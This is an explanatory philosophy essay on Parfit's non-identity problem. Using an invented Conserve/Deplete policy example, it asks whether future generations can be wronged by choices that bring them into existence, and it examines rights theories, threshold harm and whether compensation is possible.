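# Can a group be wronged by the choice that brings its members into existence, and what compensation could a future generation be owed?

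## What is the puzzle about people who owe their existence to a harmful choice?

The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying that a choice harms or wrongs people who would not have existed without it. It matters to law and politics as well as moral philosophy, because energy, climate and land policies affect who will live later and how well they will live. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the problem, and *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), supplied the case from which much of the later debate starts.

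In a case Parfit called Depletion, a community must either conserve certain resources or use them up. If it uses them up, the quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, then much lower for many centuries because people have to find substitutes for the lost resources. In one version, Lesser Depletion, the later people still live much better than people do now. In the other, Greater Depletion, they live about as well as people will on average over the next century. Their lives are worth living in both versions.

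Which people will be the community's descendants depends on what the community does. This is a problem for the natural objection to depletion, which is that it is bad for those descendants.

### How a policy changes who is born

Each person grew from one egg and one sperm out of millions. If her parents had conceived a child a few months later, that child would have grown from different cells and been someone else. Parfit claims that if a person's parents had not conceived her within a month of when they did, she would in fact never have existed. He chose a month to keep the claim uncontroversial. He thought a difference of a few seconds in timing would almost certainly mean a different sperm, but the egg might be the same.

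The claim does not depend on the theory that a person's cells of origin fix her identity. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considered a rival theory on which Plato could have had different parents if another Greek couple had had a child who wrote *The Republic*. People who hold that theory can still agree that no other couple would in fact have had such a child.

Policies affect when children are conceived and by whom, because they alter where people work, whom they meet and how they spend their evenings. Parfit's example was the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so, he thought, changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of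 whom would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part.

The changes then compound over generations. A person can appear under both of two policies only if both her parents do, and only if they conceive her at the same moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of children whose parents exist under both policies are conceived at the same moment under each, and that people pair off at random. The share of people common to both futures is 90 per cent in the first generation, 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) in the second, and then 48, 21 and 4 per cent. By the seventh generation, roughly 200 years on, about 15 people in 10 million would have been born either way. Real couples do not form at random, so the overlap could last longer in isolated places, but 90 per cent is a high estimate for a policy that affects everyone's daily life.

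Parfit compared the way a choice changes who is later born to ripples spreading in a pool. He thought it plausible that after one or two centuries, the populations resulting from different choices would have no members in common. He asked doubters how many people alive today could truly say they would have been born even if no one had invented railways and cars.

An identity-affecting choice changes which people will come to exist. Parfit divided such choices into those that leave the number of people the same and those that also change the number. Same-number choices are simpler and are enough to raise the problem.

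### Conserve and Deplete

In this invented example, a country chooses between two policies, Conserve and Deplete, and 200 years pass.

| Policy | People alive in 200 years | Welfare level of each |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 10 million | 80 |
| Deplete | 10 million different people | 50 |

Welfare here is a score for how well a person's life goes as a whole. A life above 0 is worth living. The decent minimum is 60, which is the level everyone is owed, if there is such a level. The exact figures are for convenience. Parfit assumed only that lives can be roughly compared, and his case did not include a decent minimum.

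A woman alive under Deplete has a quality of life of 50. If her country had conserved, she would never have existed, and the lives at 80 would have belonged to other people. Her life is worth living, so it is not worse for her than never existing. Some philosophers think that causing a person to exist can benefit her, and on their view Deplete benefited this woman. Others think that existence cannot be a benefit, and on their view Deplete left her neither better nor worse off. Parfit found both positions defensible and pointed out that the puzzle remains on either one, because the choice is not worse for her.

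The same is true of each of the other 9,999,999 people. Yet the policy still seems open to a serious objection, because it results in 10 million lives at 50 when there could have been 10 million at 80.

The difficulty arises because the choice determines who will exist, not because the harm comes much later. Parfit separated the two issues with a pair of cases about nuclear waste. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a storage tank, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Those people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so his laziness is plainly worse for them, even though none of them existed at the time. In the second, a community picks a risky energy policy to gain a somewhat higher standard of living, and a similar catastrophe follows two centuries later. These victims would never have existed under the safe policy, so we cannot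 say that the choice made things worse for them, even though the deaths and injuries are much the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same reasoning to a real case, climate change. Any significant climate policy will change when a very large number of people are conceived, so a responsible policy will probably bring better-off people into existence without making any particular person in the distant future better off.

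On a person-affecting view, an act can be wrong only if it harms or wrongs someone who exists or will exist. If harming people means making them worse off, it seems to follow that Deplete wrongs none of the people born under it. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse, and it can be wrong to bring it about, even if it is worse for no one. Deplete is easy to criticise on this view, because lives at 50 are worse than lives at 80, whoever lives them. But an impersonal objection doesn't identify anyone who was wronged, so it doesn't by itself explain how the people living at 50 could be owed anything.

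### What it takes to have a right

Rights matter here because they connect a wrong to a particular party. The central kind of right is a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), one party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty *to that party* to do it. For instance, an employer has a duty to an employee to pay wages, so the employee has a claim to be paid. Some duties are not owed to any specific person, such as the duty rich people may have to give to charity.

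On the interest theory, which some philosophers reject, rights protect their holders' interests. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, someone has a right when, other things being equal, an aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. Distant future people seem to meet this condition, since they will need drinkable water and people now can foul it. They do not have to hold rights today, because a present act can frustrate the interests on which their later rights will rest. But the identity problem returns, because a right against a particular act requires some interest in that act not happening, as Herstein (2009) observed in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*. The woman at 50 does not obviously have an interest in her country having chosen Conserve.

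On the will theory, rights give their holders control. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the right-holder as "a small scale sovereign" over someone else's duty. Someone who has been promised something by a friend can insist that the friend keep the promise or release the friend from it. Will theorists think she has a right to have the promise kept because she has that power.

Someone born in 200 years cannot hold a present-day minister to a duty or release her from it, because by the time that person can speak, the minister will be dead and the resource gone. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner concluded that future people who never overlap with the present generation cannot hold rights against it. Herstein found a deeper obstacle in cases where an act determines who will exist. A person has to exist to choose, so she can never have had a choice about an act on which her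 existence depended. We can speculate about what she would have chosen, but Herstein doubted that the imagined choice of a person with no identity has much to do with the values, such as autonomy, that lead people to the will theory.

This is a difficulty for the rights of future people only if the will theory is correct, and that theory has a well-known problem. Infants and comatose adults cannot control anyone's duties either, so a will theorist has trouble granting them even a right not to be tortured. The interest theory has difficult cases too. A man may have a strong interest in the lottery paying his wife for her winning ticket, yet the right to the payment is hers. Still, anyone who wants to defend the rights of people who will live 200 years from now has good reason to start from the interest theory.

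### Harming, wronging, infringing and violating

These words are close to interchangeable in ordinary speech, and the puzzle is much harder to think about if they stay that way.

Harm usually means comparative harm, which is making a person worse off than she would otherwise have been. Sometimes people instead compare her condition with how she was before the act. Neither comparison works for the woman at 50, because she did not exist before Deplete and would never have existed without it. Some philosophers therefore add threshold harm, which is causing someone to exist, or to live, below a level that everyone is owed. With the decent minimum at 60, Deplete causes threshold harm to 10 million people and comparative harm to none of them.

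To wrong someone is to fail in a duty to her, which is different from harming her. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular, and on an impersonal objection, Deplete would be wrong in the same way. People also often harm others without wronging them. A baker who opens a better shop across the road may ruin her rival, but she doesn't wrong him, because he had no right to keep his customers. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson writes in *Causality and Rights* that nobody believes that causing someone harm entails infringing her right, because there are "too many obvious exceptions".

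A person infringes a right by acting against it, and violates the right if the act is also unjustified. In Joel Feinberg's standard example, a backpacker breaks into a stranger's cabin to save his own life. He infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, and most people think he should pay for the damage. Chapman, introducing a volume of essays on compensatory justice, reported Loren Lomasky's explanation that the justified invasion upset a moral balance that only compensation can restore. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, however, argues against the general thesis that whoever infringes a right acquires a duty to compensate for the costs.

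The distinction matters for Deplete because governments often have decent reasons for using up resources. A country that depleted an aquifer to end a famine might violate no one's right and still owe something to the people who later have to live without that water.

### Four possible holders of the right

A right has to belong to someone or something. Herstein's discussion yields four candidates.

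One is the particular individual. Herstein imagined an arrow shot into a crowded wood. If it takes five minutes to land, nobody yet knows whom it will hit, but the victim already exists and the archer has a duty to her. If it takes a hundred years, the victim does not yet exist when the archer shoots. The woman at 50 is like this second victim, because when her country chose, it was not yet settled that she would exist.

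Another candidate is the person as an instance of a type, such as "anyone living in this country in 200 years". Both policies produce people who fit that description. A person has a type-based right because she fits a protected description, whoever she turns out to be, much as disability rights belong to whoever is disabled. The type itself is only a set of properties, with no welfare and no ability to hold a right, so the right has to belong to the people who fit the description.

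A collection is a number of individuals taken together, like the passengers on a train. When the train breaks down, the passengers' inconvenience is just the sum of each passenger's inconvenience. Collections can still make a moral difference. In Herstein's example, many future Americans live to 150. None of them alone could require people today to make sacrifices for the pension system, but their combined interests might. He called this a collective right, meaning a right grounded in the interests of many individuals, none of whose interests would be enough alone. Similarly, 10 million people's interests in water are a much stronger reason for a whole country to leave an aquifer alone than one person's interest, which is a weak reason by itself.

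A group has interests that are not just the sum of its members' interests. A military unit, for example, can do very well by winning a battle in which most of its soldiers die. A group right rests on interests of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* uses the term both for rights of groups that have their own moral standing and for rights that members hold jointly, but only the first are group rights in the narrow sense. These matter especially for the puzzle because a nation might exist under both Conserve and Deplete even if none of its members would.

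### Restitution and compensation

Restitution is giving back what was taken or restoring what was damaged. A thief who returns a bicycle makes restitution. Compensation is giving something of equivalent value for a loss that is not undone, as when a careless driver pays a woman who has lost a leg.

Both seem to need a victim, since the bicycle has to go back to somebody and the money has to be for somebody's loss. Both also seem to need a baseline, which is the condition we compare with the claimant's actual one. The baseline for the bicycle is the situation before the theft, and for the leg it is roughly the life the woman would have had if the driver had been careful.

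In Deplete, the country could perhaps refill the aquifer, which would restore a damaged thing. It is less clear whether this would also give anything *back* to the people living at 50, since they never had the water. They would need some prior claim to it, and Parfit denied that people have rights to a share of any particular resource. He saw no objection to losing the water if new technology gave them the same range of opportunities without it.

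It is hard to find a baseline for compensation. The obvious amount is 80 minus 50, or 30 for each person, but no one living at 50 has lost a life at 80, because without the choice she would never have been born. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Cohen (2009), who asked how anyone could have a claim to compensation for a wrong without which she would not exist. The entry adds that if taking money from presumably innocent people is justified only when the recipients really are victims, then someone who cannot show a loss seems to have no claim to that money. Measured against the decent minimum, the woman at 50 is 10 short, but she is owed that 10 only if falling below the minimum can make her a victim of the choice that created her.

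## Why might it be true that no one is wronged?

The woman at 50 can have a claim to compensation for Deplete only if she is a victim of it, and several philosophers think she is not. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, defends an argument for this conclusion about a single child. A woman called Wilma can conceive now, in which case she will have a blind daughter, Pebbles. Or she can take a pill once a day for two months and then conceive a different, sighted child, Rocks. Pebbles will have a life well worth living. Boonin concludes that Wilma does nothing wrong by having Pebbles, and he thinks the same reasoning covers risky public policies. For Deplete, it goes like this:

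1. Deplete does not make the people living at 50 worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
3. Deplete harms no one else, because the people who live before the shortage gain from it.
4. An act that harms no one wrongs no one.
5. An act that wrongs no one is not wrong.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that Deplete wrongs no one, and together with premise 5 they imply that Deplete is not wrong at all. Most replies deny one of the five premises.

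| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| The same people could have existed and been better off under some third policy | 1 (the people at 50 are not worse off) |
| Causing someone to live below a decent minimum harms her | 2 (harm means making someone worse off) |
| Deplete harms a nation, or children who are already alive | 3 (it harms no one else) |
| Deplete infringes a right without harming the person who holds it | 4 (no wronging without harm) |
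| Deplete makes the outcome worse, though worse for no one | 5 (no wrongdoing without a victim) |

A person can try to identify a victim by denying any of premises 1 to 4. Someone who denies only premise 5 can say that Deplete is wrong but has to agree that it wrongs no one.

Premise 1 is harder to deny than it may seem. Boonin discusses a challenge from the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who points out that many choices have more than two options. Suppose a doctor can do nothing for a dying patient, give him a medicine that partly cures him, or give him one that fully cures him. The doctor gives the weaker medicine, and would have done nothing if he hadn't given it. The patient is better off than he would have been, but he still seems to have a complaint. Boonin answers that the doctor harmed him earlier, by ruling out the full cure. If Deplete's planners had ruled out a policy that would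 have given the *same* 10 million people lives at 80, those people would have a similar complaint. But the planners could not have aimed at such a policy, because almost any change to daily life over 200 years would have led to different people.

Person-affecting views differ on the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a view "strong" if it recognises only comparative harm. On a "weak" view, what matters is still what happens to particular people, but an act can harm or wrong someone without making her worse off than if she had never existed.

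Premise 4 is false as a general rule, but Boonin doesn't need it to hold in every case. He considers a police officer who steals $5,000 from someone when he would otherwise have caused that person $8,000 of damage. The theft leaves the victim $3,000 better off, but it still wrongs him because the officer had no right to take the money. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Boonin's earlier book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, he holds that there may be cases of wronging without harming, but that Wilma's is not one of them. So the disagreement is about whether Deplete is more like the theft or Wilma's choice. Critics reply that even if the woman at 50 has a right against Deplete, she would gladly waive it.

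### Do people have to exist before they can have rights?

A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion without comparing anyone's welfare. In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George argued that future generations do not exist now, so they cannot now have anything, including rights. Griffith's *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time* collects similar passages from Ruth Macklin, who thought that rights belong to actual people and not to possible ones, and from Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek, who thought the meaning of the verb "to have" settles the question. Griffith summarizes the argument as saying that future people do not exist and whatever does not exist cannot have rights, so future people cannot have rights.

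If this argument worked, it would also apply to choices that don't affect who exists. Even Parfit's lazy technician, whose victims would have existed anyway, would have violated no one's rights. Beckerman and Pasek accepted this kind of implication. They imagined someone preparing a bomb to explode in 200 years, and said that it would harm many people but would not violate their rights, because those people had no rights when the bomber planted it.

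The usual reply is that the bomb's victims *will* have rights when it explodes. De George's point about the present tense would excuse the bomber only if no rights except those that exist today could limit what people do today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no reason to accept this assumption. The reply also does not require future people to have a right to be born, or us to know who they will be. A duty to leave people enough to live on depends on their being human, whoever they are.

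This needs explaining, because the bomber would have a duty now that corresponds to a right no one has yet. Griffith's explanation relies on eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real. For an eternalist, being 200 years away is like being 200 miles away. The victims have their rights when they live, the bomber has his duty when he lives, and planting the bomb is part of what violates the victims' rights. Many philosophers reject eternalism, but the usual reply doesn't depend on it. Even someone who thinks only the present exists can say there will be people whose rights the explosion violates.

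Beckerman and Pasek also argued that no one can have a right to something that is impossible to provide. If Billy destroys a toy, Tommy can no longer have a right to that toy, although he may have a right to compensation. Likewise, they thought, people born after the coal or clean water is gone cannot have a right to it. Griffith replies that we should ask what was possible when the people with the duty could still act. Deplete's planners could have left the water in the ground. Even if Beckerman and Pasek were correct, their own example suggests that compensation may still be owed when restitution is impossible.

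Griffith sets the non-identity problem aside. If eternalism is true, the woman at 50 is as real as anyone alive today and has rights at her own time, but Deplete is still not worse for her. Anyone who thinks she is a victim must therefore also answer the argument from premises 1 to 4.

### What follows if no one is wronged?

People who accept that choices like Deplete wrong no one draw different lessons from it. The philosopher Thomas Schwartz, who set out the problem in *Obligations to posterity* (1978), drew the most sweeping one. According to Carter, he concluded that the welfare of distant generations cannot justify long-range policies such as conserving energy, controlling pollution or limiting population growth. He allowed for indirect obligations to conserve resources, which are not obligations to posterity. *Environmental Ethics*, an essay on his argument, accepts that the argument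 is formally valid but denies that his general conclusion follows from it. In Deplete, conserving would not have benefited any of the people at 50, but this rules out an obligation to conserve only if every such obligation must benefit someone in particular.

Some legal scholars also accept the argument, including the international lawyer Anthony D'Amato. Crespi, in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, considers dumping nuclear waste in the Pacific in barrels that might last 200 years. He thinks that under conventional secular, consequentialist ethics we don't owe it to distant generations to refrain, so we should judge the policy by its effects on people who exist now. However, he would count existing people's concern for posterity, even if he thinks it rests on a mistake. If most of them oppose dumping, "then let's not do it". On this approach, a country should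 choose Conserve only if the people alive today benefit from it or care enough about the future, and its reasons to conserve would weaken if they stopped caring.

Heyd (2009), in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, defends a strict person-affecting view. He rejects the idea that never existing has a value of zero for a person. Someone without a bank account has no balance at all, rather than a balance of zero. Similarly, when a person never exists, there is no one for whom non-existence could be good, bad or neutral. The argument applies to miserable lives as much as to good ones, which makes the view harsh. If Deplete led to lives at −20, Heyd would still deny that those people's interests gave the country a reason not to create them.

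Heyd explains the apparent wrong by looking at people who already exist. Suppose one couple can only ever have a seriously ill child, while another couple could have a healthy child by waiting a year but choose not to. The two ill children are equally badly off, but we judge the couples very differently. Heyd takes this to show that we are really judging the parents' characters. Bramble also appeals to character in *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*. But character explains only part of what seems wrong with Deplete. A government might deplete an aquifer reluctantly, after careful thought, and this would not improve the lives at 50. Boonin adds that a bad motive need not make an act wrong, since a father who gives his daughter a kidney only to avoid his wife's anger still does the right thing.

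Heyd allows that a tribe or nation could have rights, but he applies the same limit to groups as to individuals, so no group can complain that a different group should have existed instead. He also thinks we very rarely choose which communities will exist. If he is right, most nations affected by a policy like Deplete would have existed either way, and the non-identity problem would not stop them from being victims.

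Boonin accepts the conclusion that Wilma did nothing wrong because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He requires a solution to have support besides the fact that it makes her act wrong, to defeat weaker versions of the premise it targets, and to avoid implications even less plausible than that conclusion. He also tries to make the conclusion easier to accept with a case in which you can save only one of two drowning children, who are alike except that the nearer one is blind. He thinks you may save the nearer child because it is more convenient. That seems right, but partly because it would be unfair to the blind child to count his blindness against him. No one is waiting to be created, so choosing Rocks would not be unfair to Pebbles in this way.

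*The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* (2022) raises a different problem, that Boonin's argument seems to permit creating a person whose life is *not* worth living when one could have created someone with a good life.

Boonin thinks Pebbles would have good reason to feel entitled to an apology and compensation if she had been born sighted and Wilma had then blinded her. He sees no such reason when Wilma's only alternative was to have a different child.

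Boonin allows one kind of wrong without a victim. It can be wrong to let something of great value be destroyed when saving it would require little sacrifice, and he uses this to explain why it would be wrong to let humanity go extinct. Wilma destroys nothing, so the exception does not apply to her, but Deplete might destroy an aquifer or an ecosystem. If such things have great value in themselves, Boonin's principle could make Deplete wrong, although the woman at 50 would still not be a victim.

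### Wrong without a victim

Parfit denied that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone, and he tested the idea with two medical programmes. A pregnant woman with Condition J will have a child with a certain disability unless she receives a simple treatment. A woman who conceives while she has Condition K will have a child with the same disability. K can't be treated, but it always goes away within two months. A government can afford only one programme. Pregnancy Testing would find and treat women with J. Preconception Testing would find women with K and advise them to wait before conceiving. Under either programme, 1,000 women a year would have a child without the disability instead of a child with it.

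If the government cancels Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that treatment would have prevented. If it cancels Preconception Testing, another 1,000 children will have the disability, but these children would never have existed if their mothers had waited to conceive. Parfit thought the programmes were equally worthwhile. On his No-Difference View, it makes no moral difference that one programme changes who is born.

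Parfit proposed that, when a choice does not change the number of people who will live, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who might have lived. By this standard, Deplete is worse than Conserve by a total of 300 million points of welfare. On the No-Difference View, the objection to Deplete is as strong as if it had lowered the *same* 10 million people from 80 to 50.

Heyd sees a radical moral difference between the two kinds of case. He reports that other philosophers try to combine person-affecting and impersonal reasons while giving more weight to the person-affecting ones. He doubts that they can explain how to compare a wrong to one actual person with worse outcomes for a thousand people who would not otherwise have existed.

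Impersonal views also face problems when the choices lead to different numbers of people. Suppose Deplete led to 20 million people with a welfare level of 50. Total welfare would be 1,000 million, compared with 800 million under Conserve, so a view that adds up welfare would favour Deplete. Taken further, this reasoning leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. A view that averages welfare would favour Conserve, but Heyd points out that it could imply severe restrictions on who should have children. These problems do not undermine the verdict on the original example, where both futures contain 10 million people.

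Parfit later defended a "wide" person-affecting approach in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), on which causing someone to have a good life benefits her, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. We can then object to Deplete because it gives people smaller benefits than Conserve would have given to others. But that is an odd basis for a claim to compensation, since it treats the woman at 50 as someone Deplete benefited.

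The No-Difference View concerns which programme a government should fund, not who can complain afterwards. A child whose disability came from Condition J can say that she would have been better off if the government had funded treatment, but a child whose disability came from Condition K cannot say this about a programme that would have led her mother to wait to conceive. The two programmes could be equally worthwhile even if only the first child would have a claim if her programme were cancelled.

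### Duties to people who are already alive

Another approach denies premise 3, that Deplete harms no one besides the people at 50, by finding victims whose existence does not depend on the choice. Mazor (2010), in *Liberal justice, future people, and natural resource conservation*, argues that adults owe it to one another to conserve resources for later people. For example, if all of today's adults must leave a fair share to the next generation and one of them uses too much, the others have to make up the difference.

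Gheaus (2016) argues in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations* that today's adults owe today's children a world that can support adequate lives indefinitely. Every child, she claims, has a right to the prospect of an adequate life. For anyone able to be a good enough parent, such a life includes the opportunity to raise children. To raise them justly, one must be able to give them adequate prospects too, including the opportunity to become parents on the same terms. The same reasoning then applies to every later generation.

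Suppose today's adults leave enough for their children and grandchildren, but not for their great-grandchildren. Their children must then give up parenthood, raise children without giving them adequate prospects, or pass the same choice on. Gheaus compares this to Mary taking Ann on a surprise holiday to a place with only enough drinking water for the people already there. Ann must either go thirsty or take water from someone else. Even if she could easily take it, she has a complaint against Mary for putting her in that position.

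In the worked example, the people at 50 are about seven generations away and fall below the decent minimum of 60. If we count a life at 60 as adequate, Deplete wrongs the children who were alive when the country chose it, because it leaves them at the start of a chain of generations that ends in inadequate lives. If Deplete led to lives at 65, it would not be wrong on this version of the argument, although lives at 80 would still be better on an impersonal view. Gheaus notes that a principle of equality between generations would require more. The argument also weakens if a later generation could repair the damage. On the version that requires only adequate lives, today's adults fail in their duty only if the world could not support such lives even after later generations tried to offset the damage.

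An obvious worry is that this gives the wrong reason. The suffering of the people who live in a ruined environment seems worse than their ancestors' difficulties with parenthood. Gheaus agrees that the right to raise children is less important than rights to goods such as food and clean water. She aims to find a duty of justice that holds even if the non-identity problem has no solution.

Carey (2022), in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem*, says even more explicitly that these are probably not our strongest reasons. He argues that people have a strong interest in being able to choose to raise a child with a good chance of a fully flourishing life. If a distant generation will lack that ability, its members cannot flourish fully. Their parents therefore could not raise fully flourishing children either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to children alive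 today. Carey concedes that a policy might benefit today's children enough to outweigh this loss, especially if it provides basic goods such as food or healthcare. This concession weakens his argument against Deplete, which brings two centuries of gains before the shortage.

He compares our position to Albert's. Albert should not steal from Betty because the property is hers, but he has also promised Charlie that he will not steal from her. The promise is a good enough reason to leave Betty's property alone, even if Albert cannot explain why theft is wrong. But if Albert steals it anyway, apologizing to Charlie would not give Betty anything back. In the same way, duties to today's children can protect later people without giving those later people a claim. Gheaus describes her duty as one *concerning* distant generations but not owed to them. The children whom Deplete wronged will be long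 dead by the time the woman at 50 is born, and they lost a fair opportunity to become parents, not the 30 points that separate her life from a life at 80.

### A wrong without a creditor

If Deplete is wrong only impersonally, there is no one to whom the country owes repair. The country still has a strong reason to choose Conserve in the first place. If it chooses Deplete anyway, the same concern for how well lives go gives people a reason to improve the lives at 50, but an equally strong reason to produce the same improvement for anyone else. On a view that simply adds up welfare, raising 10 million people in another country by 30 points each would make up the whole loss of 300 million points, even though the people at 50 would receive nothing.

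A concern for the worst off would direct more help to the people born under Deplete, but this would be redistribution. Suppose a neighbouring country also has people at 50, because of a natural drought. They would have as strong a claim to help as the people born under Deplete, and the duty to help would fall on whoever was best able to. Compensation in the strict sense requires a particular party to make up a particular loss because of what that party did, so the people in the drought could not demand it from anyone.

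## Can a person have a right against the act that created her?

If Deplete infringed a right of the woman at 50, she has a complaint against her own country that the people in the drought lack. One way to defend such a right is to argue that an act can wrong someone without harming her. The other is to argue that Deplete did harm her, in a sense of "harm" that doesn't require making her worse off.

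### Wronging someone who ends up better off

The philosopher James Woodward defended the first idea in 1986. Magnusson (2018) retells Woodward's best-known case in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*. An airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket for a flight because he is black. The plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him.

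On Woodward's view, a right protects a particular interest, and a gain to some other interest does not cancel the infringement. Smith's right protected his interest in equal treatment, so it was still infringed even though he was lucky enough to miss the crash. Similarly, breaking a promise can wrong the person who received it even if keeping it would have left that person worse off.

Smith would have existed whether or not he got a ticket, and the airline could have respected his right by selling him one. Deplete's planners had no comparable way to respect a right of the woman at 50. But just as the airline did not turn Smith away to save him, the planners did not choose Deplete to give this woman a life. They wanted a higher standard of living for two centuries.

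Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, described a case in which the act that seems to wrong someone also creates her. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and sell her into slavery. Her life is hard but worth living. The contract is not worse for her, because without it she would not have existed. Yet it is very hard to believe that the parents did nothing wrong.

If the parents could still refuse to hand over the child after the birth, the sale itself raises no non-identity problem, because it makes an existing child worse off. Roberts makes this point about choices with more than two options. The problem arises only for the earlier steps of signing the contract and conceiving under it.

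Kavka explained the wrong by extending Kant's ban on treating people merely as means to include creating them merely as means. That explanation fits Deplete badly, since the planners do not create anyone in order to use her. A rights-based explanation is that the parents knowingly created someone whose right to freedom others would violate. This applies to Deplete only if people have a right to a standard of living that a life at 50 fails to meet, which is more controversial than a right not to be a slave. The slave also has an owner who violates her right every day, whereas the people at 50 may have no contemporary who is wronging them.

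### Harm below a threshold

The other strategy relies on threshold harm, and the philosopher Lukas Meyer has developed a detailed account of it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an action or a failure to act harms a person only if:

1. it causes her to come into existence below the threshold, or to be below it when she already exists (allowing this also counts);
2. she would not be in that state if the agent had not interacted with her at all; and
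3. the agent, if unable to avoid causing such harm, does not keep it as small as possible.

If the threshold is 60 and Deplete leads to lives at 50, Deplete meets all three conditions. It brings the woman into existence 10 points below the threshold. Without it she would not be in that state, because she would not exist. The country could have avoided the harm altogether by choosing Conserve. The conditions are only necessary for harm, not sufficient, but defenders of the account would treat this case as harm. They would also measure full compensation by the threshold, so the woman could ask for a life at 60 but not one at 80.

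Now suppose that Deplete led to lives at 65. The first condition fails, so Deplete does no threshold harm, even though everyone is 15 points below the level that other people would have enjoyed under Conserve.

The second and third conditions prevent some odd results. Herstein objected that a shorter version of Meyer's account treats some improvements as harms. For example, a charity might raise someone from 30 to 45 when it could not have done more. She is still below 60, but she would have been without the charity too, so on the fuller version the charity does not harm her. Under the third condition, if every available policy led to lives below 60, a country that chose the best of them would not harm the people who later lived at 55.

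The threshold account seems to miss some ordinary harms, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia imagines a thief who steals a new convertible from a rich man's mansion. The owner remains far above any plausible threshold, so the theft does him no threshold harm. This leads to a disjunctive account, on which an action harms someone only if it meets *either* the threshold conditions or the ordinary comparative one. With the threshold at 60, the three accounts give these results:

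| What the policy does | Comparative | Threshold | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the same people from 80 to 50 | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Lowers the same people from 80 to 65 | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Creates people at 50 instead of others at 80 | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Creates people at 65 instead of others at 80 | No harm | No harm | No harm |

The disjunctive account is the most plausible of the three, but it fits awkwardly with Parfit's No-Difference View. A policy that lowers the same people to 50 harms them in two ways, while a policy that creates different people at 50 harms those people in only one, so the objection to the first policy may be stronger. At 65 the difference between the policies is greater, because the first harms 10 million people and the second harms nobody.

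These results depend on where the threshold is. If it were the average level among a person's own contemporaries, Deplete would harm no one, because everyone alive in 200 years would be equally badly off. If it were the level of the generation that made the choice, and that generation lived at 70, lives at 65 would also fall short. Herstein doubts that each generation must match the last, since conditions sometimes worsen in ways no one can prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia favours basic needs, such as food, because lacking them damages anyone in any period.

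Boonin and others suspect that philosophers choose a threshold above "a life worth living" just to get the answer they want. Magnusson replies that a higher threshold has independent support, because existing children have rights to adequate health, nutrition, shelter and care, and these rights imply a right to be born into conditions where such things are possible. He adds that anyone who separates wronging from harming has no obvious reason to set the threshold at a life worth living. That seems right, although it supports a threshold of roughly this kind and not an exact figure.

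Two other philosophers reject the comparative test without relying on a score for a whole life. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, counts causing pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity as harm, even if the person would not otherwise have existed. On her account, Deplete could harm a woman whose life scores 65 if the shortage gave her kidney disease, but the harm would lie in the disease, not in her life scoring 65 instead of 80.

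Seana Shiffrin argues that harms and benefits are not opposite ends of one scale. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm to save his life, because this prevents a greater harm. Breaking someone's arm without consent to give him a benefit he didn't need is different, even if the benefit is larger. Shiffrin thinks creating a person is more like the second case, since no one suffers by never existing. On this view the woman at 50 has a complaint, but so does everyone else, including the people at 80 under Conserve, because every life contains some serious harm. Their complaint is presumably smaller than hers.

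### Rights for whoever fits the description

A right must belong to someone as well as be a right to something. In Herstein's example, an archer shoots a slow arrow into a wood, where it lands a hundred years later. It is hard to say to whom he owes a duty when he shoots.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar answers that moral principles give rights to people under general descriptions. Magnusson illustrates this with Smith, who had a right to equal treatment because he was a citizen, not because he was born to particular parents on a particular day. Any other citizen who asked for a ticket would have had the same right. Kumar, a contractualist, thinks we owe it to each other to follow the principles no one could reasonably reject, and that a person who breaks one wrongs whoever turns out to be in the position it protects.

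These are type-based rights, like the rights of disabled people, and Herstein shows that many laws confer such rights. A rule could protect "anyone in the wood whom the arrow injures", and the victim would have a right under it once she existed. Herstein applies this to future individuals but not to generations as groups, because he thinks a generation's members have too little in common for the group to hold rights of its own.

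The type-based account explains who holds the right, but not why Deplete infringes it. If the archer's decision to shoot had also changed who was born, the victim would still fit the description, but the shot would not have been worse for her as long as her life was worth living. The account therefore also needs something like the threshold. If anyone living in this country has a right to a life at 60 or above, the woman at 50 has a complaint and the woman at 65 does not.

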